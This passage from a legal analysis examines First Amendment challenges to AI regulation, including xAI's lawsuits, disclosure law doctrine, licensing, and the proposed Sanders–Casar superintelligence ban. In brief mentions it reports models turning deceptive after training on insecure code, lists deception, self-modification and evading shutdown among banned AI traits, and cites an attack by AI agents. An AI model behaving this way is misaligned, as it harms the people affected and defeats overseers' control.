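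The governor signed a much narrower replacement on 14 May, which relies on notices to consumers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under Chung's order, xAI can ask for an injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general has scheduled a hearing on the proposed rules for 26 October and that the lawsuit is still pending. If xAI continues, it will probably have to focus on compelled disclosure, because a duty to notify consumers is much harder to describe as an order to retrain Grok. xAI has already raised a related objection to a California law on disclosing training data. A trial court denied it an injunction in that case, and xAI appealed.

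### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

In May 2026, Minnesota became the first state to ban tools that "nudify" pictures of real people. Only one legislator voted against it. The law forbids companies to let people access, download or use a tool that alters or generates an image to show an intimate part of an identifiable person that wasn't visible in the original, if the result is realistic enough to fool a reasonable viewer. Penalties can reach $500,000 per violation.

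xAI, whose Grok Imagine tool edits and generates images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It said the law was "an overbroad, content-based ban on free speech and the tools of visual expression", as CBS News' *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit* reports. Gizmodo describes one of its examples, an AI image of two well-known politicians, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The company argued that harmless or satirical pictures like this could break the law.

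In *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), Judge Donovan Frank of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota twice refused to block the state's ban on AI nudification. On 31 July he refused an emergency order because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended the law for the length of the lawsuit. His two main reasons were that the delay strongly suggested xAI didn't face irreparable harm, and that the public interest favoured the state "steeply" because the harm from nudified images was undisputed (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). Frank called the constitutional issues "complex" (MPR News, 2026) and didn't resolve them.

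The Minnesota Attorney General's Office took the functional position in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), arguing that the ban controls what a tool can do and that offering a tool isn't speech. It borrowed a comparison from *Green*, a case about the federal law against selling tools that break the digital locks on copyrighted works. The appeals court in that case said that selling such tools has no more to do with expression than selling lock picks for breaking into bookshops. The office also cited the Third Circuit's ruling on files for printing guns as a holding that such code isn't expressive, although that court never decided the point.

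The harder question is whether the ban is content-neutral, because one must look at what an image shows to tell whether it breaks the law. Minnesota's lawyers replied that the ban's purpose is to stop people from using nudity as a weapon, whatever ideas an image might also express. Sunstein's reasoning about deepfakes gives their argument some support, since the law applies only to altered or generated images. But the injury comes from what viewers see and believe, so a court could easily reject the comparison with laws that confine adult cinemas to certain areas because of crime nearby.

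The state also argued that xAI couldn't assert its users' rights because its interests conflict with theirs, since xAI says it prohibits nudification and has sued people who used Grok for it. This is a good argument about users who want fake nudes, but it is less convincing about someone who wants to make the sumo picture, whom xAI would presumably be happy to serve. Conway let Character Technologies assert its users' rights, but that company wasn't suing any of them for what they had done with the app.

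On 2 October, the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit put the law on hold during xAI's appeal. CBS News' *Federal appeals court pauses Minnesota's AI "nudification" ban* reports that the one-sentence order gave no reasons. Courts usually grant a hold only to a party with a reasonable chance of winning, so the order is an encouraging sign for xAI, but it doesn't settle whether the ban is constitutional or which test applies.

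In February the same court had let Minnesota keep enforcing a different law, against deepfakes meant to influence elections. The court denied an injunction to Mary Franson, a state legislator who had challenged that law, because she had waited 16 months to request one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The two outcomes suggest that the judges didn't consider a three-month delay too long. The court didn't address in either ruling how much the First Amendment protects deepfakes.

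### Would these rulings help a law against catastrophic capabilities?

A trial judge's order doesn't bind any other judge, so a court hearing a challenge to the bioweapon rule could ignore *Garcia*. An Eighth Circuit decision on the merits of Minnesota's ban would bind federal trial courts there and in six other states, and judges elsewhere would probably read it closely.

Minnesota's law is the most similar of the three to the bioweapon rule, because it forbids companies from offering a tool with a particular capability. But the state's lawyers could point out that some images within the ban, such as child pornography, clearly have no First Amendment protection, which makes it hard for xAI to get the whole law struck down. A safety regulator couldn't make the same argument, because accurate instructions for altering a virus don't belong to any established category of unprotected speech.

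The evidence of harm is different too. Three women told Minnesota legislators what had happened after a man they trusted made fake pornography of them, and xAI accepted that the state had an interest in preventing such harm. A government defending the bioweapon rule would have to rely on test results and expert predictions about an epidemic that hasn't happened, and a developer would dispute them. A judge might still give great weight to a small chance of mass deaths, but Frank's order doesn't show how to do that.

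Conway's ruling on products gives only limited support to AI safety regulation. If a model explains how to make a pathogen, the danger comes from the explanation, which falls on the "ideas or expressions" side of her distinction. The ruling is more useful for defending duties that don't depend on what a model tells anyone, such as securing its weights against theft.

xAI's claim in Colorado is the most threatening to safety regulation, because a law that makes a developer remove dangerous knowledge from a model also interferes with its choices about training. Even if a court accepted the claim against Colorado, though, it might do so because the state had imposed its own view of fairness. A rule against helping people make pathogens doesn't take a side in a political argument, so a developer would have to show that the First Amendment protects its training choices from neutral rules as well.

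## Which safety rules short of a ban are most open to challenge?

The main AI safety laws that American states have passed so far require developers to disclose publicly how they build and test their models. Legislators could also require outside audits of models, a licence before release, or secrecy for dangerous research. A law that only required testing would be the hardest for a company to defeat in court, and a secrecy law the easiest. xAI is already challenging a disclosure law, though such laws seem mild, and judges disagree about which legal standard applies to them.

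### Two tests for compelled disclosure

If a state makes xAI publish a statement about Grok, the speaker is xAI, so it doesn't matter whether Grok's answers are speech, and Salib's arguments don't help the state. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), who work at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, explain in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that courts start from strict scrutiny because a law that tells a company what to say is content-based. The state gets an easier test if the statement is commercial speech, a category that includes advertising and, less certainly, other information about a product.

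One of the easier tests for a law to pass comes from *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980). Under this form of intermediate scrutiny, a law restricting truthful commercial speech must directly advance a substantial government interest and be no more extensive than necessary. New York had banned an electric utility from promoting the use of electricity. The Supreme Court agreed that the state had a substantial interest in saving energy, but it struck down the ban because it also covered advertisements for efficient devices that wouldn't have increased consumption.

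A more lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could make him mention the costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial" statements if they are reasonably related to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws pass this test.

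Judges disagree about how far Zauderer reaches. Courts have applied it to many facts about products, such as meat's country of origin, but a minority view would limit it to preventing deception. Judges also disagree about what counts as uncontroversial. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply Zauderer to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because the notices concerned abortion. The Ninth Circuit applied it a year later to a warning about carrying phones in pockets, although people disagreed about the radiation risk. But courts have since rejected cancer warnings about acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, and glyphosate, a weedkiller, because scientists disagreed about the danger. This suggests that laws about AI risk could be vulnerable too, since experts disagree about that risk at least as much.

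### xAI's challenge to California

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train any generative AI system available to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the data, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material or personal information. xAI sued in federal court on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It claimed that California was compelling it to speak, taking its trade secrets without compensation, and enforcing a law too vague to follow.

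Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law in *X.AI v. Bonta* on 4 March 2026. He thought the required summaries were probably commercial speech because they tell people about a product they might use. Someone with medical questions, for example, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

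xAI had also argued that California was trying to change Grok's opinions by exposing the data behind them. It cited a passage about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the passage came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to censor models.

The judge was inclined to call the summaries factual and uncontroversial, but he still applied Central Hudson because the Supreme Court has rarely used Zauderer outside misleading advertising. He thought some consumers could probably learn something useful from the summaries, but he wasn't sure that they would help much or that California had required only what it needed. He concluded that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning but hadn't shown that it was likely to win, which a preliminary injunction requires.

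xAI's trade secret claim failed at this stage because the company hadn't identified its secrets precisely enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general summaries. If California accepts those, Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, expects xAI to have trouble showing that the law forces it to reveal anything valuable.

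On appeal, xAI wants strict scrutiny. MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026) reports xAI's complaint that Bernal recognised that "consumer curiosity" was not a sufficient reason for the law, then let the law stand because California might later find a better one. xAI has a point, because Central Hudson requires the state to justify its law. A safety reason might be stronger than curiosity. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, says that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with biological and other weapons, and that outsiders can't tell whether a company has done so unless it discloses its data. But a high-level summary may not be detailed enough to show this.

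California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech" and wants a more lenient test than Bernal's (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. The judges seemed sceptical of xAI and mentioned recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change (Atkins, *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, 2026). But Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court hadn't ruled and the law was still in force (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026).

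The grounds on which a court decides xAI's lawsuit could matter more to other AI transparency laws than who wins. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* explains that a ruling for xAI on vagueness or trade secrets would do little damage to other laws. A ruling that subjects compelled disclosures to strict scrutiny could threaten nearly all of them, including California's SB 53, Illinois's SB 315 and New York's RAISE Act.

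### Facts and opinions in SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and disclose how they assess and reduce risks. It only partly follows the advice of Sokhansanj and Arnold, who recommend that legislators ask for facts instead of judgments, tie each disclosure to a product, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a contested issue.

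The duty to publish a plan that the company already has is the least open to challenge. In 2024 a Ninth Circuit panel suggested that a state could make social media companies disclose their existing moderation policies. But it blocked a California law that made them report on subjects the state had chosen, such as hate speech and misinformation. The court also blocked a law requiring online businesses to report on risks to children, because the law made them "opine" about harmful content.

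An estimate of how much a model would help someone make a weapon is also an opinion about risk. California could answer that its children's law made companies judge which content was harmful, while SB 53 is about catastrophes. That answer works well for a model that might attack a power grid by itself, but less well for one that might explain how to alter a virus, because the company again has to judge whether what people read is harmful.

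California's climate laws raise the same problem. SB 253 requires companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires them to report their financial risks from climate change. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* reports that at a hearing in January 2026, Ninth Circuit judges explored the difference between standardised data and a narrative based on a company's judgment. Akin's *What's Next for SB 253 and SB 261?* reports that later that year the court kept all of SB 261 on hold as likely unconstitutional, along with SB 253's rules on emissions by a company's suppliers and customers. SB 53's risk assessments seem closer to the reports SB 261 requires than to a count of a company's own emissions.

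SB 53 is also less closely tied to commerce than AB 2013. Information about training data can help a customer choose a chatbot, but a plan for preventing an epidemic mainly protects people who may never use a chatbot. A court could still treat the plan as commercial speech, because business customers may care how careful a developer is, but Bernal's reasoning about consumers comparing products doesn't automatically apply to such plans.

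SB 53 does decide which risks developers must discuss. It defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, and a developer has to address that risk even if it considers such fears exaggerated. But each developer describes its own thresholds and methods, so the state isn't dictating a conclusion as it did with the cancer warnings. California could make the law even easier to defend in court by asking which tests a company ran and what the scores were, and letting readers decide how worried to be.

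SB 53 also lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. Sokhansanj thinks this makes a claim that the law takes their property less likely to succeed. The objection to compelled speech remains, because developers still have to publish the rest.

Most scholars in this debate accept that the government can require the disclosure of some plain facts. They disagree about disclosures that go beyond plain facts, and about how strictly courts should review disclosure requirements. Lyons generally expects intermediate scrutiny, while Barthold wants strict scrutiny even for a notice telling minors that a chatbot isn't human.

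### Does a duty to test burden speech?

An evaluator who tests a model in private doesn't tell the company what to say or stop anyone from using the model, just as a health inspector who examines a restaurant's kitchen doesn't stop anyone from eating there. On the functional position, this is ordinary product inspection. Even someone who thinks outputs are fully protected would need to identify the speech that the inspection restricts.

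According to Transformer, xAI's appeal could endanger the transparency measures in Illinois's SB 315, among others. If Illinois orders a company to let an outside auditor examine its models and to publish the findings, a ruling for xAI on compelled speech would apply to the publication but not to the examination.

As in *Chiles*, though, calling a law a regulation of conduct doesn't always protect it. California had forbidden employers to punish workers for skipping meetings about the employer's political or religious opinions. According to National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Keeps California’s “Captive Audience” Meeting Ban on Hold*, the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny in 2026 because the law applied only when the employer expressed an opinion on those subjects. An audit rule that covered only models that discuss politics would have the same defect, but one that covered every model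 above a certain size would not.

The developer's best argument is that retraining a model to pass a test on weapons might also change what the model says about politics. Mark and Scher point out that developers don't fully understand the effects of training. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and some of the models then gave malicious and deceptive answers in unrelated conversations. Such a side effect would be an accidental burden on speech, to which courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny at most. Mark and Scher think a better understanding of training could reduce the side effects.

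If Illinois made a company publish an auditor's report, the disclosure problem would return. The company wouldn't have to give its own opinion, but it could object to publishing the auditor's. The state could avoid that objection by having the auditor report to an agency, which would then publish a summary, because a government may speak for itself.

### Licences before release

A company that had to wait for an official to approve its AI model could argue that the requirement is a prior restraint. Scholars agree that the government may license dangerous machines but not newspapers, and they disagree about which of these an AI model resembles. The bill against superintelligence that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 also provides for federal approval of models, whereas California's SB 1047 would have relied on developers' own certificates of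 safety.

Courts allow some licences for speech, such as permits for parades, if the rules limit what officials can do. Mark and Scher take four safeguards from the Supreme Court's cases:

- The law has to set clear standards. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), officials could refuse a parade permit for reasons as vague as public "welfare", and they had made it clear that civil rights marchers would never get one.
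- Officials have to decide promptly. In *FW/PBS v. City of Dallas* (1990), a licensing system for sexually oriented businesses failed partly because it had no effective time limit.
- The applicant has to be able to go to court.
- The government has to justify a refusal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a cinema owner showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Court reversed his conviction because Maryland made exhibitors prove that their films deserved protection.

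These safeguards are harder to provide for AI than for film. A censor can watch a film in an afternoon, but testing an advanced model can take weeks. Mark and Scher worry that agencies are too slow for AI. The law would also need a more precise standard than "safe", and they suggest starting with the policies in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe dangerous capabilities.

The last safeguard conflicts with the main idea of an approval scheme. Mark and Scher want developers to demonstrate that a model is safe, as drug companies do for a new drug, but they also say that the government must justify a refusal. They don't explain how to combine the two. A law might require the developer to supply the evidence and then require the agency to prove the danger in court if it refuses approval. That would be weaker than drug regulation, because the developer would win when nobody knows whether the model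 is safe.

Mark and Scher add that a content-neutral licence doesn't need procedural safeguards, but this overstates the case they cite, *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), which concerned permits for large events in parks. The Court excused the city from the special procedures that apply to film censorship, but it still required adequate standards and effective review by a court.

They accept that a court might find a licence content-based, because evaluators read a model's answers, and might therefore apply strict scrutiny. To argue that the licence would survive, they rely on *Holder*, in which the Supreme Court upheld the ban on helping terrorist groups without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. They think the argument is stronger for biological weapons than for a loss of control over AI, which some judges may find too abstract. But the law in *Holder*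 covered only help that people coordinated with listed foreign groups, whereas a company that releases a model offers it to everyone.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute says in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* that the subject is outside its team's expertise and that the work is "a starting point for future work". That caution is justified, particularly about the burden of proof. Mark and Scher still give policymakers sensible advice, which is to assume that courts will give AI models a high level of protection and to write the safeguards into the law from the start.

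### Keeping research secret

A law that made AI research secret would face the strictest First Amendment test. Mark and Scher's model for such a law is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, even outside the government. A secrecy label doesn't stop a newspaper from publishing unless the government enforces it. In 1971 the government went to court to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and the Supreme Court ruled against the government. Justice Stewart wrote separately that he couldn't say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Mark and Scher take their standard for secret AI research from this case.

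The government met the standard once, in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to publish "The H-Bomb Secret", an article Howard Morland had written from public sources and interviews. A federal trial judge ordered the magazine not to publish it, reasoning that free speech couldn't include information destructive enough to endanger life itself. While the magazine was appealing, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. No appeals court ruled on the order, so it doesn't bind other judges.

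Few other decisions exist, partly because a public trial over leaked secrets can reveal more secrets. Officials often punish the leaker without going to court.

*The Progressive* is weak support for AI secrecy. The destructive power of a hydrogen bomb was well known, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government can now cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, but that did not come close to irreparable damage to the nation. A paper on training models more efficiently is also several steps away from a disaster, because someone would still have to get the chips, train a model, and misuse it or lose control of it.

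Published papers are better protected than weights because a scientist writes a paper to tell other people something, which counts as speech under every theory in this debate, including the strictest no-speech theories. Weights are harder to fit into those theories because nobody reads them. Mark and Scher suggest that research at a company might get less protection than research at a university. That seems doubtful for a paper in a scientific journal, which isn't an advertisement even if a company employs its author.

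Research secrecy is a poor substitute for controls on models, because the government would find it much harder to stop a paper from being published than to restrict one company's weights. This is so even if the paper explains a new training method that could help every well-funded laboratory build a dangerous model. The government has more freedom to protect its own secrets, because it can require researchers to sign secrecy agreements before seeing them.

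The table shows the test a court would probably apply to each instrument under each position.

| Instrument | Broad-protection position | No-speech position | Functional position | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing facts, such as data sources | Zauderer or Central Hudson | Same | Same | The company is the speaker, whatever the status of its model's outputs |
| Publishing opinions about risk | Central Hudson or strict scrutiny | Same | Same | The company has to take a position on a disputed subject |
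| Testing and audits with private results | Rational basis, or intermediate scrutiny if passing changes what the model says | Rational basis | Rational basis | An examination alone doesn't stop or compel speech |
| Licence before release | Strict scrutiny if approval depends on answers, otherwise intermediate, with safeguards for speech licences | A legitimate reason, or intermediate scrutiny if outputs are tools for speaking | Rational basis | The positions disagree about whether a model is more like a publication or a machine |
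| Secrecy of privately written papers | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Same | Same | People wrote the papers to communicate with other people |

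## What would a ban on superintelligence forbid, and who could challenge it?

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, pause work on other advanced systems and then require federal approval for them. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced it on 3 September 2026 and unveiled the full bill on 23 September. The sponsors' summaries and press reports agree on its main parts but differ on some details that could matter in court.

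### What the bill would ban

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the short summary Sanders and Casar issued with the announcement, defined superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covered AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covered AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the U.S. government. The press release of 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the first definition to AI that exceeds people across most domains. A model that translates, programs and drafts contracts about as well as a competent professional might have met the earlier definition, but it probably wouldn't meet the later one if people still did better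 in most other fields.

According to both summaries, the bill would forbid anyone to "develop or deploy" superintelligence. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds acquiring and distributing it, while a Hong Kong news report, HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*, adds possessing and funding it. If possession alone is a crime, someone who keeps a copy on a home computer could cite *Stanley v. Georgia*, which protected the private possession of obscene films at home. That person would have much less basis for challenging a ban that covered only development and deployment.

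The bill also bans AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify their own functions. HK01 also mentions evading shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks. Casar told reporters that the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

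This part of the bill is much closer to existing technology than the ban on superintelligence. The item on weapons resembles the bioweapon rule. Unless the law defines deception narrowly, the item on deception could cover almost any chatbot, since a model that can write a persuasive lie has some capacity to deceive.

### The pause, federal approval and the penalties

The pause would apply to systems whose training takes at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, according to the Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust this threshold every year. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion operations a second, would reach it in about twelve days. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above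 the threshold, or deploy one that wasn't already public.

After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get final approval before releasing it. According to Tom's Guide, the department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, change it or disable it. The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

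Tom's Guide reports that company decision-makers and individuals who don't belong to any company could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. The sponsors compare this to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other employees could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

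The sponsors' reasons are mostly about what AI systems do. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, cites the July attack by OpenAI's agents and says that people have recently used AI to create new viruses. It also quotes promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if their technology became unsafe. These reasons would help a government defend the law, because none of them is an objection to what a chatbot says about politics. The government could also call witnesses from the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thinks the most likely result of the current path is an "existential catastrophe for humanity".

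The Senate bill, S. 5493, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, were both in committee in early November. The Democrats had just won control of both chambers, and Representative Yassamin Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wanted a pause and a ban at the top of the party's agenda. But bills expire when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce theirs when the new Congress meets in January 2027. They would probably also need two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, since President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would encourage superintelligence.

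### Bloomington's ordinance

On 4 November 2026, the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 for a much simpler ban, which forbids anyone from distributing superintelligence or deploying it "into the premises of any citizen or business in our City". RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), a critical commentary, points out that a company with no servers in Indiana could break this rule by letting one resident use its app. The city could fine the company up to $2,500 a day.

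The ordinance covers technology capable of "vastly outperforming any human" and of improving itself autonomously. Council member Dave Rollo, who wrote it, accepted that the city couldn't currently enforce it. He hoped hundreds of other cities would pass similar laws and force legislators at higher levels to act. Indiana Public Media's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* reports that the council removed possible fines for users before the vote, because Rollo said the ban had always been aimed at developers and deployers.

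Mayor Kerry Thomson announced on 19 November that she would veto the ordinance. In Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance*, she says the ordinance did not specify how the city would identify violations, what authority it had or what enforcement would involve. She was especially troubled that the city might have to monitor private digital activity. That concern bears on the First Amendment, because officials checking whether residents use a forbidden system might have to look at what they read at home. The council can override a veto with six votes, according to Indiana Public Media's *City council fails to override mayor's veto of Kirkwood Avenue closure* (2026), a report on an earlier dispute.

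Fred Cate, a law professor at Indiana University, called the ordinance "pointless" because the meaning of superintelligence is so malleable. He compared it to a law against drugs that are "too strong". Cate was not making a free speech argument, but a vague definition also makes it harder to tell who can sue.

### Suing over a system that may not exist

To challenge a law in federal court, a plaintiff needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy. She doesn't have to break the law first. She can bring a pre-enforcement suit, meaning one filed before the government has punished her, if she shows that she intends to do something the Constitution arguably protects, that the law arguably forbids it, and that she faces a credible threat of enforcement. The Supreme Court allowed such a suit in *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* (2014),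 in which an anti-abortion group wanted to accuse members of Congress of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, but Ohio made it a crime to tell certain lies in a campaign.

A company that wants to challenge the permanent ban would have trouble showing that its injury is imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their conversations with people abroad. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing because their fear depended on a series of guesses about what officials and judges would do. If a company hopes to build superintelligence after its next few models go well, its claim of injury also depends on guesses. Its stated ambitions would help only a little. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, announced superintelligence as its only planned product, but a court would want to know when the company expected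 to build it.

The company would also have to decide what to tell the judge about its next model. Saying that the model will surpass people in most fields would help the government prove the danger, but denying it would let the government reply that the ban doesn't apply. *Driehaus* eases this problem, because the anti-abortion group in that case insisted that its accusations were true, and the Court said a plaintiff needn't confess that it will break the law. A developer could likewise deny that it was building superintelligence but argue that prosecutors might disagree. Disagreement among experts would support that argument, and Indiana Public Media lists Cate among those who think AI has already reached superintelligence.

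Even if a company has standing, a judge might consider the case too early to decide. The judge would have no superintelligence output to read and no record of how people use it, as there would be in a case about an existing chatbot. Nobody can say how much of that output would be essays and how much would be commands to machines. Defense Distributed lost in the Third Circuit because it didn't explain what its files were, and a challenger to this ban might be unable to give such an explanation because it might not have any files yet.

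These difficulties mostly disappear if the company challenges the pause. A developer can calculate how many operations a training run will take, so it can tell a judge that a run scheduled for next month would be a crime. The ban on precursor characteristics also gives some companies a present injury, because their existing models may have those characteristics. The first lawsuit would therefore probably challenge one of these provisions, and a court could decide it without ruling on the permanent ban.

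If a company trains a banned model while a president who opposes the law controls the Justice Department, a later administration could still prosecute it, because federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring charges. Few executives would accept that risk when the penalty is up to 20 years in prison.

### What each plaintiff could say

A developer that has to cancel a training run could argue that the law suppresses its expressive choices about what to teach a model and which values to give it. Özden's argument for Anthropic and Paradis's argument about compilations would both support this claim, although the threshold applies whatever values the developer chooses.

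The developer may have a better claim against the ban on fine-tuning. Suppose a company's public model starts giving slanted answers about an election, and the company wants to train it to be more even-handed. If the model is above the threshold, The Standard's account of the pause suggests that the company could leave the slanted version online but couldn't retrain it. A newspaper that had to keep its current editorial line until a new government department was fully staffed would have an obvious First Amendment complaint. The government could answer that the company may still change the model's written instructions, provided that this doesn't count as modifying the system. It could also argue that the pause is meant to freeze capabilities and that nobody chose the slant.

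A researcher could argue that the law stops her from sharing her work with other scientists. The university biologist who trained a small model on papers about viruses would have used far fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. But her model might still help someone design a biological weapon, and the prison sentences apply to individuals as well as companies. In Rozenshtein's view, her claim would be stronger for the training script than for the weights. But the reported prohibitions concern AI systems, and prosecutors might concede that a script alone is not an AI system. She could then publish the script safely, but she would lose her standing to sue over it.

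A company that wants to offer a finished model through a website could argue that the law restricts the model's answers, the company's own decisions about what the model should refuse, and customers' access to both. It could also call the approval requirement a prior restraint. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing* (1988), the Supreme Court let a newspaper challenge a permit rule for newspaper boxes on public property without applying for a permit, because the rule gave the mayor too much discretion. An AI company could cite that decision if a court treats its model as speech. During the pause, the company could not apply for approval at all, so its injury would be even clearer.

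The company could also try to rely on its users' rights, as Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to do. In the nudification case, Minnesota objected that xAI's interests conflict with its users'. That objection would be weak here, since the company and the customers waiting for its model would both want it released.

A user suing for herself could argue that the law keeps her from reading the model's answers or using it to write. Under Bloomington's ordinance, her injury would have to be the loss of access, because the council removed the fines for users. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), people claimed that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove other users' posts. The Supreme Court said that listeners have standing only if they have a "concrete, specific connection to the speaker". A historian who has tested an unreleased model and planned a book around it might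 be able to show such a connection, if a court accepts a model in place of a speaker, but someone who would just like to hear from a superintelligence one day probably couldn't.

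## Which points of doctrine would decide that challenge?

Suppose Congress passes the Sanders–Casar bill, and a developer sues because the pause would stop a training run planned for next month. The developer would probably also challenge the ban on precursor characteristics, since its current models may already have some. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), that ban applies to anyone who develops, possesses, funds or deploys a system with those characteristics, even if the system never leaves the company. Before choosing a legal test, the judge would have to decide whether the First Amendment covers any of these acts.

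### Is training a model covered at all?

The developer would start with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Pharmacies record which doctor wrote each prescription, and they sold these records to data companies, whose reports helped drug company salespeople tailor their pitches to individual doctors. Vermont barred pharmacies from selling the records for marketing, and drug companies from using them that way, unless the doctor agreed. The Supreme Court struck down the law by six votes to three. Justice Kennedy wrote that "the creation and dissemination of information are speech", and the developer would argue that training creates information because it turns a vast body of text into new data. This argument fits well with Paradis's view that a language model's weights encode the speech it was trained on.

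The government would point out that Kennedy found "a strong argument" that the records were speech but said the Court didn't need to decide. It would argue that the Court objected to Vermont's law because it kept the records from people whose message the state disliked and let others have them, whereas the bill treats developers alike, whatever they want their models to say. Kennedy also repeated that a law aimed at commerce or conduct may burden speech incidentally. For example, a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign.

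Under the functional position, training is conduct because the developer is running computations to reduce a model's error, and Congress may regulate that as it regulates any industrial process. Paradis and Özden would say the First Amendment covers training because people make expressive choices in it. Volokh and colleagues don't need to settle this question, because their argument rests mainly on the rights of people who read the outputs.

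A judge who thought training was pure conduct would still have to consider the customers who want to read what the finished model writes, because the bill also forbids deployment. Even Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein, who think outputs are generally nobody's expression, accept in their Lawfare article that the First Amendment gives some protection to tools for expression. So the government wins outright at this stage only if the court takes the functional view of every act the bill forbids.

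### Is a rule about capability a rule about content?

If the First Amendment covers at least some of what the bill forbids, two cases about signs largely determine whether courts would apply strict or intermediate scrutiny.

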